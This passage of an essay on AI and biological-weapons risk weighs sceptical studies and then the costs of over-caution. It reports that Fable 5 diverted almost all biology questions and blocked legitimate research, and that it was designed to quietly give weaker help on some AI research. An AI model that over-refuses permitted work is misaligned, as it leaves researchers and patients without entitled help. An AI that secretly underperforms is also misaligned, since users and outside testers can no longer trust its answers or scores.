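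Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain, from information through materials and laboratory skills to release, and to pay more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology. They did not ask for proof in the form of an attack. They also opposed requiring companies to run tests that lacked a sound theory or method.

The review's criticism of early studies holds up well, since later trials have confirmed that written answers are a poor substitute for bench work. Its conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk is more dated. Small studies can easily miss a moderate effect, and the models they tested were far weaker than those of 2026. The review also left open what future models might do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported the company's own assessment that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

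*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, raises a more recent objection about the kind of knowledge AI provides. It argues that after every new technology since the 1980s, people have predicted that biological weapons would become easy to make, and have repeatedly overlooked practical skill and teamwork. When a Soviet institute sent detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, the factory took five years to produce it. It needed on-site help from the original scientists, then three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. Ouagrham-Gormley wants any regulation to draw on observations of what working scientists can and cannot do with AI.

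The record of failed predictions supports a low base rate, but it is a weaker guide to AI's effect because a gene-editing tool, unlike an AI model, cannot answer a beginner's questions. A small group planning a smaller attack also would not need to match a state factory making weapons in bulk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on practical skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows what one determined person can learn, though it involved chemistry, not living organisms.

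Sceptics also question the motives behind the warnings. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that advocacy groups have an incentive to focus on worst cases, while people who work in laboratories and national security see the threat as less imminent. Sceptics may have incentives too, since Peppin and three of the 12 co-authors worked for AI developers, which would bear much of the cost of new rules.

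### What over-caution costs

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it introduced filters that cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic said the new filters still generally caught harmful requests, which suggests that most of the original diversions had been unnecessary.

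Even after the change, Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate research often requires studying dangerous things. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks such work may delay treatments, and nobody can easily count the patients who would have benefited.

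Other precautions can damage trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 was designed to give weaker help with some AI research without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that users could not tell when their answers had been weakened. Outside testers could also mistake a weakened answer for the model's best and record too low a score.

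The calculation should include these losses as well as the price of the safeguard. If the $100 million precaution also prevented $150 million of useful research each year, its full cost would be $250 million and its break-even risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. The precaution would then be worthwhile at the forecasters' original estimate of 0.3% but not at their revised estimate of 0.2%, so the laboratory trial would have changed the decision.
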